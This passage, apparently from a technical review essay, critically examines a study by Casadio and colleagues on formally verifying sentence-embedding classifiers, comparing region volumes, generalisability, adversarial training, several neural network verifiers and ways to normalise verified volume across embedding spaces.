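| Letters deleted | 3.46 · 10⁻³¹ | 1.62% | 1.24 · 10⁻³² | 39.62% |
| Letters replaced | 9.84 · 10⁻³¹ | 0.94% | 3.43 · 10⁻³¹ | 37.49% |
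| Character-level, mixed | 1.54 · 10⁻³⁰ | 0.87% | 7.66 · 10⁻³¹ | 39.71% |
| Word-level, mixed | 1.28 · 10⁻³⁰ | 1.80% | – | – |
| Rephrased by Polyjuice | – | – | 2.01 · 10⁻²⁸ | 50.09% |

On the robot dataset, the character-level boxes with the largest average volumes are the hardest to verify. The word-level boxes are an exception, because their average volume is close to that of the mixed character-level boxes but their verifiability is twice as high. On the medical dataset, the Polyjuice boxes have the largest average volume, 22,000 times that of the boxes for inserted letters, and are the easiest to verify.

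Either shape matters more than volume here, or a few very large boxes dominate the Polyjuice average. The second explanation is plausible, because a language model may rewrite one sentence thoroughly and hardly change the next. The researchers list 989 Polyjuice boxes, but the total volume they give, 1.63 · 10⁻²⁵, is only about 811 times the average, which leaves about 178 boxes unaccounted for. These may be flat, missing or left out for some other reason. Flat boxes would matter a great deal, because a box that has shrunk to a single point is verifiable whenever the classifier gets that point right.

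An uneven distribution of sizes has the opposite effect on generalisability. If the typical word-level box is smaller than the cube, we would expect it to contain fewer variants. The boxes actually contain more, which suggests that their shape helps.

Alignment with the data can have a large effect at constant volume. Suppose the variants of a sentence scatter around it normally and independently, with a standard deviation of 0.04 along 15 axes and 0.01 along the other 15. A cube with ε = 0.05 contains practically all variants along each narrow axis but only 79% along each wide one, so the share inside the cube on all axes is 0.79¹⁵, or about 3%. A box with half-widths of 0.1 on the wide axes and 0.025 on the narrow ones has the same volume and contains 69% of the variants.

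This doesn't make the box easier to verify. For a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size, the cube is the easiest to verify of all boxes with a given centre and volume, because its half-widths have the smallest sum. In the example, the half-widths sum to 1.5 for the cube and 1.875 for the aligned box, so the aligned box needs a 25% higher score at its centre. An aligned box is easier to verify than the cube only if the classifier is less sensitive along the axes where the variants spread. That may well be true of a good classifier, since changes that keep the meaning should not affect its answer, but the experiment did not measure it.

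Comparing boxes sentence by sentence could separate the effect of size from that of shape. For each word-level box, one would draw a cube with the same centre and volume and run the verifier on both. One could then give each sentence the box shape of another sentence, to see whether the shape has to fit the individual sentence or only the general spread of the data along each axis. Casadio and colleagues report neither comparison, and their evidence that shape matters is stronger for coverage than for provability.

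The medical dataset adds little on this point. The Polyjuice boxes have 201 times the average volume of the cubes with ε = 0.05, so the two are not compared at equal volume. The boxes have higher generalisability, 28.74% against 28.49%, but the difference is only 28 variants out of 11,209.

### How unseen the test variants are

The researchers tested coverage on variants of the same sentences they had drawn the boxes around. Generalisability therefore measures whether a box around a known question contains further variants of that question, not whether the boxes contain a question that a new user phrases independently. A stricter test would embed positive sentences kept out of training and count how many fall into a box.

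Some of the variants in the test set may not be new. Casadio and colleagues used six word-level variants to build each box in the robot dataset, and the test set contains changes of the same six kinds. Some of these changes involve little randomness. "Are you a robot?" has one verb, so a program that changes the tense will probably produce the same sentence every time. If that sentence helped to build the box, it lies inside the box by construction. The researchers do not mention removing such duplicates.

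The size of the test set suggests that it may also include the variants used to build the boxes. Eleven kinds of change, each applied four times, should give 44 variants per sentence. But if there are 2,890 sentences, as the total volumes imply, the 144,500 variants come to exactly 50 per sentence. The six extra variants match the number in each word-level box, though this could be a coincidence.

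A generalisability of 47.67% means that the word-level boxes contain an average of 23.8 of the 50 variants per sentence. Excluding the six that are inside by construction leaves 17.8 of 44, or 40.5%. If those six are as likely as the others to lie in a cube, the figure for the cubes stays at 38.5%, and the advantage of the word-level boxes would shrink from 9 percentage points to 2.

The overlap is much clearer in a later experiment of the same study, where Casadio and colleagues built boxes from up to 16 variants per sentence, including rephrasings by Vicuna. For the robot dataset they generated 14,450 character-level variants, 17,340 word-level ones and 12,223 rephrasings. These add up to 44,013, exactly the size of the test set. The medical variants also add up to the size of their test set, 15,530. Because Vicuna does not return a fixed number of usable rephrasings, a second, independent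 set would be very unlikely to have the same size.

The results of that experiment fit this reading. Its generalisability figures change with the classifier even when the boxes stay the same, so they must count only variants inside proved boxes. For the baseline network on the medical dataset, Marabou proved 58.71% of the boxes, and these contained 58.82% of the variants. On the robot dataset, the figures were 2.56% and 2.85%. If half of the test variants had fallen outside the boxes, as in the earlier experiment, we would expect the second figure in each pair to be about half the first. The two figures would be nearly equal, as they are here, if most variants lie in their own boxes by construction. In that case, generalisability measures largely the same thing as verifiability.

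Overlap between the test set and the original sentences can be ruled out, although the formula for the test set seems to include them. Each original sentence lies in its own region by definition, so if the test set included them, the 989 small cubes of the medical dataset would contain at least 989 test points instead of ten.

The composition of the medical test set is unclear. The published list has twelve kinds of change. Applying each four times would give 48 variants per sentence, but the set has 11,209 variants for 989 sentences, or about 11 each. The list also includes negation and changes to verb tense and number, which the researchers say elsewhere in the paper they did not apply to medical queries.

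### Variants inside proved regions

In the baseline experiment, generalisability counts variants that fall inside any region, whether or not the verifier proved that region. The 47.67% for the word-level boxes is therefore the share of variants inside a box, not the share that a certificate covers. ERAN proved fewer than 2% of these boxes.

We can estimate the certified share by multiplying generalisability by verifiability. This assumes that proved regions contain as many variants as unproved ones and that each variant lies in only one region. The next table gives the result for ERAN.

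| Regions | Robot | Medical |
|---|---|---|
| Cubes, ε = 0.005 | 1.7% | 0.09% |
| Cubes, ε = 0.05 | 0% | 1.4% |
| Semantic boxes | 0.9% | 14% |

On the medical dataset, the estimate is clearly higher for the semantic boxes. On the robot dataset, it is higher for the tiny cubes than for the word-level boxes, because ERAN proves nearly all of the cubes, though they contain few variants. With Marabou, the estimate for the word-level boxes rises to 5.6%. The tiny cubes could not exceed 1.95% even if a verifier proved every one, because they contain only that share of the variants.

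These figures are rough. Proved boxes are probably smaller than average and contain fewer new variants, which would make the true share lower. Overlapping boxes could make it higher, because a variant counts if it lies in even one proved box. Anyone with the list of proved boxes could compute the exact share by checking whether each variant lies in one of them.

The cubes also allow a direct test of verified volume, since all cubes with the same ε are equally large. On the robot dataset, Marabou proved 1.79% of the cubes with ε = 0.05, or about 52 of 2,890, with a total volume of 5.2 · 10⁻²⁹. ERAN proved about 2,563 of the cubes with ε = 0.005, with a total volume of 2.6 · 10⁻⁵⁷. The total volume of the 52 large cubes is therefore 2 · 10²⁸ times that of the small ones, but by the estimate above they contain only 0.7% of the variants, compared with 1.7% for the small cubes. With the large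 cubes, 98% of the original sentences also have no certificate.

On the medical dataset, the set of cubes with the larger verified volume also covers more variants. ERAN verified about 49 large cubes and 968 small ones. The large cubes have 5 · 10²⁸ times the total volume of the small ones and contain an estimated 1.4% of the variants, compared with 0.09% for the small cubes. On the robot dataset, the ratio of volumes is almost the same, but the small cubes cover more variants. A developer therefore could not have determined from the volumes alone which set covers more variants.

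The published figures are not enough to calculate the verified volume of the semantic boxes, because the boxes differ in size and the average includes both proved and unproved boxes.

### The share of the training space

Casadio and colleagues also compare the total volume of each set of regions with the volume of the "training embedding space", the smallest box that encloses all sentences in the dataset. This box has a volume of 6.14 · 10⁻⁵ for the robot dataset and 1.43 · 10⁻⁵ for the medical one. They find it encouraging that regions covering so little of this space contain up to 47.67% of the new variants.

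| Regions | Total volume | Share of the space, as a fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, ε = 0.005 | 2.89 · 10⁻⁵⁷ | 4.71 · 10⁻⁵³ |
| Robot, ε = 0.05 | 2.89 · 10⁻²⁷ | 4.71 · 10⁻²³ |
| Robot, word-level boxes | 3.7 · 10⁻²⁷ | 6.03 · 10⁻²³ |
| Medical, ε = 0.005 | 9.89 · 10⁻⁵⁸ | 6.92 · 10⁻⁵³ |
| Medical, ε = 0.05 | 9.89 · 10⁻²⁸ | 6.92 · 10⁻²³ |
| Medical, Polyjuice boxes | 1.63 · 10⁻²⁵ | 1.14 · 10⁻²⁰ |

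These shares are fractions, although the heading of the last column calls them percentages in both the preprint and the journal version. For example, 2.89 · 10⁻²⁷ divided by 6.14 · 10⁻⁵ is 4.71 · 10⁻²³, which is 4.71 · 10⁻²¹ percent. The factor of 100 makes no practical difference to numbers this small, but the unit needs correcting when they are quoted.

Dividing the total volume of the word-level boxes by their average volume gives about 2,890 boxes, the same number as for the cubes. This supports the view that only the training part of the robot dataset contributed regions. The 14,450 character-level variants in the later experiment are also consistent with this, since they amount to exactly five for each of 2,890 sentences. The medical totals are consistent with the stated 989 cubes.

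These shares are totals for all regions, including those the verifier could not prove, so they are not verified volumes either. With ERAN, the verified share for the robot dataset at ε = 0.05 is zero.

The shares are tiny mainly because of the number of dimensions. A cube with the same volume as the robot dataset's training space has sides of 0.72, about seven times as long as those of a cube with ε = 0.05. About 50 of the small cubes would fill it in two dimensions, but in 30 dimensions it takes 6 · 10²³ to fill 1% of it, far more than the number of sentences in any dataset. But the variants lie close to their original sentences, so a few thousand cubes can contain 38% of the variants while covering almost none of the space.

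## Comparing classifiers, training methods and verifiers in one embedding space

The sets of regions compared so far differ in number, size and shape. Keeping the regions fixed and changing only the classifier removes these differences. For a fair comparison, both classifiers need to take vectors from the same embedding, with the same rotation and the same 30 dimensions. The verifier also needs to test both on the same regions for the same class. The total volume of the regions is then equal for both classifiers, and only the share of it that the verifier proves can differ.

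### The proved total

Let the regions have volumes V₁, …, Vₖ, and let pᵢ be 1 if the verifier proves region i for a given classifier and 0 otherwise. Then

proved total = p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + … + pₖVₖ.

Unlike verifiability, the proved total weights each region by its volume. The two measures can therefore rank classifiers in opposite orders even on the same regions, as in this example with three boxes in 30 dimensions.

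| Box | Mean side length | Volume | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 10⁻³⁰ | proved | not proved |
| 2 | 0.100 | 10⁻³⁰ | proved | not proved |
| 3 | 0.117 | 10⁻²⁸ | not proved | proved |

Classifier A has a verifiability of 67% and a proved total of 2 · 10⁻³⁰, while classifier B has a verifiability of 33% and a proved total 50 times as large. If each box surrounds a different question, A has a guarantee for two questions and B for one. B's total is larger because its box is 17% wider than the others, which hardly makes up for having a guarantee for one question fewer.

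The two measures cannot contradict each other if the verifier proves all the same boxes for one classifier as for the other, plus additional ones. Anyone with a list of the proved boxes for each classifier can check whether this condition holds and compute both measures.

The total volume of verified regions seems to be missing from the literature on sentence embeddings. Casadio and colleagues recommend reporting the volumes of verified regions, but their own totals also include unverified ones.

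### Training inside a box

Most classifiers need special training before a verifier can prove much about them. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss only at the embedded training sentences. The loss is a number that is large when the network gives the right class a low score. Data augmentation adds generated variants to the training set, but the network still learns only from separate points. Casadio and colleagues add five character-level, six word-level or five Polyjuice variants for each positive sentence.

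Adversarial training looks for the worst point in a whole region around each sentence and trains the network on that point. Ideally, it would choose the weights that minimise

the average over all sentences of the largest loss in the region S around the sentence.

Finding the largest loss exactly is generally intractable, as Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) explain in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. Adversarial training therefore uses the largest loss that a search finds, which may be too low. Certified training instead uses a verification method to compute an upper bound, which may be too high.

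The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a point x(0) in the region and repeats the step

x(t+1) = proj_S [ x(t) + γ · sign(gradient of the loss at x(t)) ].

The sign of the gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises along each axis, and γ is the step size. The projection proj_S moves a point that has left the region back to the nearest point inside. For a box, it replaces any coordinate that is out of bounds with the bound it crossed.

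In the standard version, the region is an ε-cube and the step size γ is a single number. Casadio and colleagues use semantic boxes, whose sides can have very different lengths, so they give each axis its own step size. Suppose a box is centred at (0.4, 0.1) with half-widths of 0.2 and 0.02, and the score is again 2x₁ − x₂. With steps of 0.05 and 0.005, the search reaches the worst corner, (0.2, 0.12), in four steps. With a step of 0.005 on both axes, it would need 40. A step of 0.05 on both axes would be longer than the narrow side of the box, so every move along that side would stop at one of its ends, and the search would miss a network's worst point if it lay between them.

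Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, extend this method to other requirements than a fixed class. The developer describes the permitted inputs by bounds on each coordinate and states a logical condition on the outputs, which the program translates into a second loss. Training then minimises

λ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − λ) · (largest second loss found in the box).

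The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to ordinary accuracy relative to the requirement. Flinkow and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and on a network that controls a glider drone.

### How much training helps

Casadio and colleagues trained networks of the same design in several ways and verified them on the same sets of regions. The first table gives accuracy on test sentences and verifiability with Marabou for the robot dataset.

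| Training | Accuracy | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | Word-level boxes | Character-level boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.57% | 1.79% | 11.69% | 4.88% |
| Augmented, character-level | 93.20% | 0.72% | 13.90% | 8.49% |
| Augmented, word-level | 94.59% | 0.24% | 11.30% | 3.87% |
| Adversarial, cubes | 92.24% | 18.46% | 41.93% | 21.99% |
| Adversarial, character-level boxes | 92.51% | 7.37% | 41.93% | 30.41% |
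| Adversarial, word-level boxes | 92.37% | 12.17% | 45.12% | 25.82% |

The second gives the same measures for the medical dataset, with Polyjuice variants in place of word-level ones.

| Training | Accuracy | Cubes, ε = 0.05 | Polyjuice boxes | Character-level boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.49% | 37.96% | 61.57% | 64.03% |
| Augmented, character-level | 93.46% | 1.14% | 49.65% | 37.05% |
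| Augmented, Polyjuice | 93.19% | 5.77% | 38.22% | 39.00% |
| Adversarial, cubes | 95.04% | 62.57% | 66.22% | 79.32% |
| Adversarial, character-level boxes | 95.09% | 51.70% | 76.58% | 77.59% |
| Adversarial, Polyjuice boxes | 93.49% | 57.45% | 82.24% | 81.94% |

Adversarial training raised verifiability in every column. On the robot dataset, training on the word-level boxes raised the share of those boxes that Marabou could prove from 11.69% to 45.12%. On the medical dataset, training on the Polyjuice boxes raised the proven share of those boxes from 61.57% to 82.24%, while adding the Polyjuice sentences to the training data lowered it to 38.22%.

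Casadio and colleagues conclude that data augmentation makes networks less verifiable. This holds throughout the medical dataset, but on the robot dataset the network trained with character-level augmentation was more verifiable than the ordinary one on both kinds of semantic box. With ERAN, however, it was less verifiable on both.

The researchers also credit the semantic shape of the boxes with much of the success of adversarial training, but the evidence for this is mixed. Training on plain cubes already raised the verifiability of the word-level boxes to 41.93%, and training on the word-level boxes themselves added only 3 percentage points. For the Polyjuice boxes, the difference is 16 points.

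The networks mostly did best on the kind of region they had trained on. The verifier also tested the same boxes used in training. The proofs are still valid, because a certificate holds however the network was trained. But boxes around sentences the network had not trained on might be harder to verify, and a fair estimate of that would require testing such boxes.

For the cubes, the total verified volume adds no information beyond verifiability, because the two rise together. On the robot dataset, training on cubes increases both about tenfold, and the total verified volume reaches 5.3 · 10⁻²⁸.

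For the word-level boxes, the proved volume could be almost any fraction of the total volume. If the boxes' widths vary by about 20%, as in the earlier example, and the verifier proves the smallest 45% of them, the proved volume will typically be less than a millionth of the total.

Training on very large regions did little to make them verifiable. Casadio and colleagues trained further networks on the shrunk box around the positive class and on the boxes around clusters. For all of these networks, ERAN failed to verify the shrunk box or any of the boxes from 50 clusters. With 250 clusters, the highest verifiability was 0.41% on the robot dataset, the same as without special training, and 6.00% on the medical one, up from 4.08%. Training on the tiny cubes with ε = 0.005 helped more, raising their verifiability from 88.67% to 98.22% on the robot dataset and from 97.86% to 99.60% on the medical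 one.

The large boxes may contain variants of negative sentences, or ERAN's bounds may be too loose. The researchers publish no Marabou results for these regions. A PGD search could settle many of the cases, since a single misclassified point rules out a proof. Troxell and colleagues note that such searches often find regions with misclassified points quickly, and that it is harder to verify a region that has none.

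### One network, four verifiers

Casadio and colleagues also compared verifiers on a single network, trained on the Polyjuice boxes of the medical dataset. All the regions enclose the same sentences and variants.

| Verifier | Shape | Verifiability | Regions proved, if there were 811 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Boxes | 88.41% | 717 |
| Marabou | Boxes | 82.24% | 667 |
| ERAN | Boxes | 57.36% | about 465 |
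| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.73% | 452 |
| CORA | Boxes | 29.10% | 236 |

The last column is inferred from a total of 811 boxes, which the published volumes imply. Most of the percentages correspond to a whole number of boxes out of 811, but not out of the 989 that the paper lists. ERAN's percentage does not correspond to a whole number out of 811, but it would fit an average over five runs.

Four of the five rows use the same network and boxes, so they have the same true number of robust boxes, which is at least 717 if α,β-CROWN is sound. CORA failed to prove two thirds of these boxes, and Marabou failed to prove at least 50. Verified volume is therefore a lower bound that depends on the verifier, its settings and its time limit.

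Marabou proved fewer boxes than α,β-CROWN. Although Marabou is a complete verifier, it can still time out, and a timeout counts as a failure. α,β-CROWN is an efficient branch-and-bound verifier that can run on graphics processors, so it can settle more cases before a given deadline. One passage in the paper reverses the result and attributes Marabou's supposed lead to the precision of its algorithm.

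Timeouts most likely explain Marabou's lower score, but the published results do not establish this because the paper gives neither a time limit nor the number of timeouts. Marabou may also have reported counterexamples that exist only because of rounding, an error that Troxell and colleagues found in several tools, or α,β-CROWN may have wrongly accepted a few boxes. One could check by running each of Marabou's counterexamples through the network and giving the unfinished cases more time.

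Timeouts probably reduce the total proved volume more than they reduce verifiability. A larger box usually has more unstable neurons, so the verifier has to split the problem into more cases. It therefore tends to time out on the large boxes, which account for most of the volume.

The choice of verifier can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. On the Polyjuice boxes, ERAN proved 59.76% for the network trained on cubes and 57.36% for the one trained on Polyjuice boxes, while Marabou proved 66.22% and 82.24%, respectively.

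Such reversals are possible because training affects both how robust a network is and how easy it is to prove robust.

Mao and colleagues define the tightness of interval bounds as the true width of the output range divided by the width the bounds give. For a network without ReLUs, tightness can be calculated by hand. Suppose the first layer makes two copies of x and the second subtracts 0.8 times one copy from the other. The output is 0.2x, so if x varies by ε in each direction, the output varies by 0.2ε. Interval bounds give ε + 0.8ε = 1.8ε, so the tightness is 0.2/1.8, or about 0.11.

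Mao and colleagues found that certified training with interval bounds greatly increases tightness, while methods that don't use interval bounds hardly change it. More proved volume after interval-based training can therefore come from tighter bounds, a more robust network or both. Tightness also restricts what a network can learn. For interval bounds to be exact in a two-layer linear network, the signs of its combined weights have to follow a strict pattern. With 30 inputs and 30 outputs, only 59 of the 900 signs can be chosen freely. The researchers see this restriction as one reason why certifiable networks tend to be less accurate.

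A better comparison would run several sound verifiers, count a box as proved if any of them succeeds, and report how many boxes contain a known misclassified point. In the experiment above, α,β-CROWN left 94 of the 811 boxes unproved. If a search found misclassified points in 60 of them, the true number of robust boxes would be between 717 and 751. One classifier is certain to have a larger number of robust boxes than another only if its lower limit is above the other's upper limit. Marabou's 82.24% and 66.22% are both lower limits, so they do not prove that the network trained on Polyjuice boxes is more robust than the other.

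The two CORA results use regions of different shapes, so they do not meet the condition of equal regions. CORA verified 216 more zonotopes than boxes. Casadio and colleagues expect that complete verifiers would also benefit from zonotopes if those verifiers supported them. One could test this by adding the extra linear layer described earlier.

But a higher share of proved zonotopes does not mean more verified volume. A zonotope can fit the points more closely than a box, and a smaller region is usually easier to prove. In 30 dimensions, a zonotope with fewer than 30 generators is flat and has zero volume. The paper gives neither the number of generators nor the volumes. If all the zonotopes were flat, the total volume would be zero for the 452 proved zonotopes and positive for the 236 proved boxes, even though nearly twice as many sentences have verified neighbourhoods with zonotopes.

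### Precision and recall

In the tables above, adversarial training costs little accuracy. The price is much higher in the study's later experiment, with up to 16 variants per box. There, Casadio and colleagues tried several embeddings and reported precision and recall as well as verifiability. Precision is the share of sentences classified as positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of positive sentences that the classifier recognises. (A footnote in the paper swaps the two definitions, but its results and discussion use the normal ones.)

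One of the embeddings comes from a GPT-based model with 2.7 billion parameters. On the robot dataset with this embedding, adversarial training raised verifiability from 0.35% to 11.63%. Recall on the test sentences rose from 87.29% to 99.80%, but precision fell from 96.74% to 60.18%.

If the test set is as evenly balanced as the whole robot dataset, these figures mean that the ordinary network mistakes 3 of every 100 negative sentences for questions about being a robot, and the trained network mistakes 66. Accuracy is about 92% for the ordinary network and 67% for the trained one. The trained network is much closer to the constant classifier, which would have 100% recall and 50% precision.

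The training method makes this kind of error likely. All the boxes surround positive sentences, so the search for worst points only pushes the network to extend the positive class. Only the ordinary negative training sentences counteract this, and many of them use nearly the same words as the positive ones.

With Sentence-BERT, the drawback is smaller and the benefit is clearer. The next table compares the ordinary network with the one trained on the new boxes. The last two columns show results on a test set of altered sentences.

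| Dataset and training | Verifiability | Precision | Recall | Precision, altered | Recall, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, ordinary | 2.56% | 95.68% | 91.29% | 94.77% | 71.86% |
| Robot, adversarial | 15.92% | 84.97% | 98.63% | 81.25% | 94.66% |
| Medical, ordinary | 58.71% | 95.23% | 93.25% | 95.20% | 89.64% |
| Medical, adversarial | 70.61% | 93.35% | 97.36% | 92.38% | 95.17% |

On the robot dataset, the trained network misses about 5% of the altered questions, compared with 28% for the ordinary one. But it also wrongly flags about 17% of unaltered negative sentences, up from 4%. On the medical dataset, precision drops by only 2 to 3 percentage points.

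Casadio and colleagues accept false alarms because they prefer an unnecessary disclosure to a missed question. This is reasonable for a filter, but verified volume around positive sentences keeps rising as the filter trades more false alarms for fewer missed questions, and does not show when the filter has become useless.

A classifier may have a larger verified volume without being more robust, simply because it labels more inputs positive. To control for this, one could adjust each network's bias until both have the same false positive rate on held-out negative sentences, then run the verifier on the adjusted networks. Any remaining difference in verified volume could not come from one network accepting more of those negative sentences than the other.

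## Comparing across embedding spaces and with certificates stated in words

The verified volumes of two networks with matching false positive rates can be compared only if both networks use the same embedding. With different embeddings, the volumes can differ by any factor, even if the two systems give the same answer to every sentence.

### Volume depends on the unit

Suppose a developer multiplies every sentence vector by a positive number c and divides the classifier's first-layer weights by c. The first layer now computes (W/c)(cx) + b, which equals the original Wx + b, so the system's answers do not change. But each verified region is now c times as wide along every axis, so its volume in the m-dimensional embedding space is cᵐ times as large.

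For the box checked by hand, setting c = 10 changes the score from 2x₁ − x₂ to 0.2x₁ − 0.1x₂, and the box then runs from 2 to 6 and from −1 to 3. The lowest score is still 0.1, at the corner (2, 3), but the area grows from 0.16 to 16. In 30 dimensions, doubling the vectors multiplies every volume by about a billion.

A developer can apply any invertible matrix A to the vectors and build its inverse into the first layer. This multiplies all volumes by |det A|, so rankings within one embedding space stay the same, but rankings between two spaces may change.

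Distances also depend on the unit, but they change only by a factor of c. La Malfa and colleagues removed this dependence by reporting their bounds on the maximal safe radius as fractions of the embedding space's diameter. The ε of a cube should likewise be judged relative to vector length, because 0.05 is a twentieth of the length of a vector of length 1 but less than a thousandth of the length of a vector of length 60.

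### The gap between S-GPT and Sentence-BERT

In their experiment with up to 16 variants per sentence, Casadio and colleagues used a Sentence-BERT model with 22 million parameters and two S-GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion. S-GPT is a family of sentence embeddings built on GPT-style language models. The researchers report that the S-GPT volumes are 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger than the Sentence-BERT volumes, and they link this to the lower verifiability of the S-GPT classifiers.

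If all the boxes have 30 dimensions, the gap is a factor of 10^(52/30) to 10^(55/30), or about 54 to 68, per axis. A difference in scale between the vectors could explain the entire gap.

The paper says the ordinary networks in this experiment were obtained in the same way as the earlier ones, which had 30 inputs. This suggests, but does not establish, that the S-GPT embeddings also have 30 dimensions. The paper does not report the S-GPT volumes or mention normalisation, in which some embedding models divide each vector by its length.

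If the S-GPT boxes do have 30 dimensions, a rough check against the published figures indicates that the S-GPT vectors were almost certainly not normalised, so at least part of the gap is a difference in scale. Normalised vectors have length 1, so no two of them can differ by more than 2 along any axis. The box around all the robot sentences has a mean side length of 0.72 with Sentence-BERT, which is within this limit. The word-level boxes in the first experiments had a mean side length of about 0.1. If the later Sentence-BERT boxes are about the same size, the S-GPT boxes have a mean side length of 5.4 to 6.8, which is impossible for normalised vectors. Even if the Sentence-BERT boxes had a mean side length of only 0.04, the S-GPT figure would still exceed 2.

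A difference in scale can't explain the lower verifiability. Multiplying the Sentence-BERT vectors by 60 and adjusting the first layer to match would leave the same boxes provable. Size could explain it only if the S-GPT boxes were larger relative to something else, such as the distance between the two classes.

Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, gives some basis for comparing embedding spaces because scaling does not affect it. Casadio and colleagues measured the share of variants whose cosine similarity to their original sentence is above 0.6. For positive robot questions with character-level changes, the share is 88% with Sentence-BERT and 98% with each S-GPT model. For Vicuna's rephrasings, it is 67% with Sentence-BERT and 79% and 82% with the S-GPT models. By angle, the S-GPT models place variants closer to the original than Sentence-BERT does, which is the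 opposite of what the volumes suggest. However, a model that places all sentences at small angles to one another would also score highly, so these percentages would be more informative alongside the similarity between unrelated sentences.

### Changing the number of dimensions

Two volumes are even harder to compare if the spaces have different numbers of dimensions, because the volumes then have different units, like a length and an area. Suppose classifier A's verified region is an interval of length 0.5, and classifier B's is a square with sides of 0.6. Their volumes are 0.5 and 0.36, so A ranks higher. Multiplying both classifiers' embedding vectors by ten changes the volumes to 5 and 36, so B then ranks higher.

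Converting both regions to the larger space does not make their volumes comparable. In the original 384 dimensions of Sentence-BERT, a box in the 30 reduced coordinates becomes an unbounded cylinder, so getting a finite volume requires limiting the 354 discarded directions. If each may vary over a width of L, the cylinder's volume is the box's volume times L³⁵⁴. This factor is about 4 · 10¹⁰⁶ for L = 2 and about 3 · 10⁻¹⁰⁷ for L = 0.5, so the result depends far more on the choice of L than on what the verifier has proved.

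The number of dimensions also affects which sentences a region contains. If a developer keeps 60 principal components instead of 30, a cube with ε = 0.05 has 10⁻³⁰ times its previous volume. It cannot contain more variants than the old cube, because each variant must also be within 0.05 of the centre on 30 further coordinates. But principal component analysis puts the directions with the least variation last, so the new cube may lose few variants or none.

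### Four ways to normalise

Several quantities are partly independent of the choice of unit, and a two-dimensional example shows how they differ. Five sentences lie at (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0.4) and (0, −0.4), and a verifier has verified the square with sides of 0.4 around the origin.

**The share of a reference region** is the volume of the verified region divided by the volume of a reference region, such as the smallest upright box around all the sentences. That box measures 2 by 0.8, so the share is 0.16/1.6 = 0.1. The "training embedding space" of Casadio and colleagues is one such reference region. Stretching any axis leaves the share unchanged because it multiplies both volumes by the same factor, but rotating the data changes the share because the new upright box has a different volume. The share also depends on the outermost sentences, so one unusual sentence that doubles the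 range on one axis halves the share of every region.

**Mean side length divided by spread** compares the width of the region with that of the data. The standard deviations of the five sentences are 0.632 and 0.253. Their geometric mean is 0.4, which equals the mean side length of the square, so the ratio is 1. Stretching an axis does not change the ratio if the spread is a geometric mean over the axes. With a single overall spread, such as the root-mean-square distance from the centre, the ratio would stay the same only if all axes were stretched equally.

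**Volume after whitening** stays the same under every invertible linear map, as long as the map is applied to both the region and the data. Whitening is a linear change of coordinates that removes correlations and gives the data a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. It divides every volume by √(det Σ), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the sentence embeddings. In the example, √(det Σ) is 0.16, so the whitened volume is 1.

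Whitening usually slants a box, and a new upright box drawn afterwards will have a different volume. Principal components avoid this problem because they are uncorrelated on the data used to compute them, so whitening only rescales each axis. Directions with almost no variation are a bigger problem, because dividing by a standard deviation of 0.001 makes a region a thousand times as wide along that axis, even though the variation there may be only noise.

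**The share of a common set of test sentences** that a system maps into its verified regions can be computed without any geometric measurement. The list of sentences is fixed in advance and is the same for every system. In the example, one of the five sentences lies in the square, so the share is 20%. This measure is generalisability restricted to verified regions.

The table shows how changing the coordinates affects these measures when the classifier is adjusted to match. In the last row, each sentence receives a third coordinate that the classifier ignores, with values from −1 to 1 that are uncorrelated with the other two. The verified region then spans that whole range.

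| Change | Volume | Share of reference box | Mean side length / spread | Whitened volume | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| Both axes ten times as long | 16 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| First axis ten times as long | 1.6 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 20% |
| Rotation by 45 degrees | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 20% |
| An ignored third coordinate | 0.32 | 0.10 | 1.31 | 2.24 | 20% |

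The share of the reference box stays the same after the last change only because the region ends exactly where the reference box does. If the region were ten times as wide, the share would be ten times as large.

The first three measures also depend on the number of dimensions. A region that is a tenth as wide as the reference box on every axis has 10⁻³⁰ of the box's volume in 30 dimensions and 10⁻⁶⁰ in 60. Taking the m-th root gives 0.1 in both cases, but doesn't show whether the additional 30 directions matter for real sentences. Only the share of test sentences has the same meaning in spaces of different dimension.

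The experiment with three embeddings already contains such a comparison. Casadio and colleagues used the same number of altered sentences for each embedding. The table gives the share of these sentences that lay in boxes Marabou verified, both for networks trained ordinarily and for networks trained adversarially.

| Embedding | Robot, ordinary | Robot, adversarial | Medical, ordinary | Medical, adversarial |
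|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 2.85% | 19.00% | 58.82% | 70.05% |
| S-GPT, 1.3 billion | 0.29% | 12.80% | 13.47% | 20.17% |
| S-GPT, 2.7 billion | 0.42% | 13.52% | 16.03% | 25.48% |

Sentence-BERT has the higher share in every column, although its boxes have far smaller volumes. With ordinary training, its share is 7 to 10 times as high on the robot dataset and about 4 times as high on the medical one. The test set probably includes the variants used to shape the boxes, so all these shares would likely be lower on new sentences. But this applies to all three embeddings, so it is no reason to prefer the ranking by volume.

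A share also has a sampling error. If 200 of 1,000 independently collected sentences lie in verified regions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17.5% to 22.5%. Fifty variants of one question provide much less information than fifty separate questions, because the variants tend to fall inside or outside the verified regions together. The list also has to include negative sentences, or the constant classifier would reach 100%.

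### Synonyms as boxes

Other certificates avoid units because they state the guarantee in words or letters. An early method, published by Jia and colleagues in 2019, gives each word a list of permitted substitutes and draws a box around their word vectors. It then uses interval bounds to prove that no combination of substitutes changes the class. If each word in a ten-word text has five substitutes, one proof covers 6¹⁰ texts, or about 60 million.

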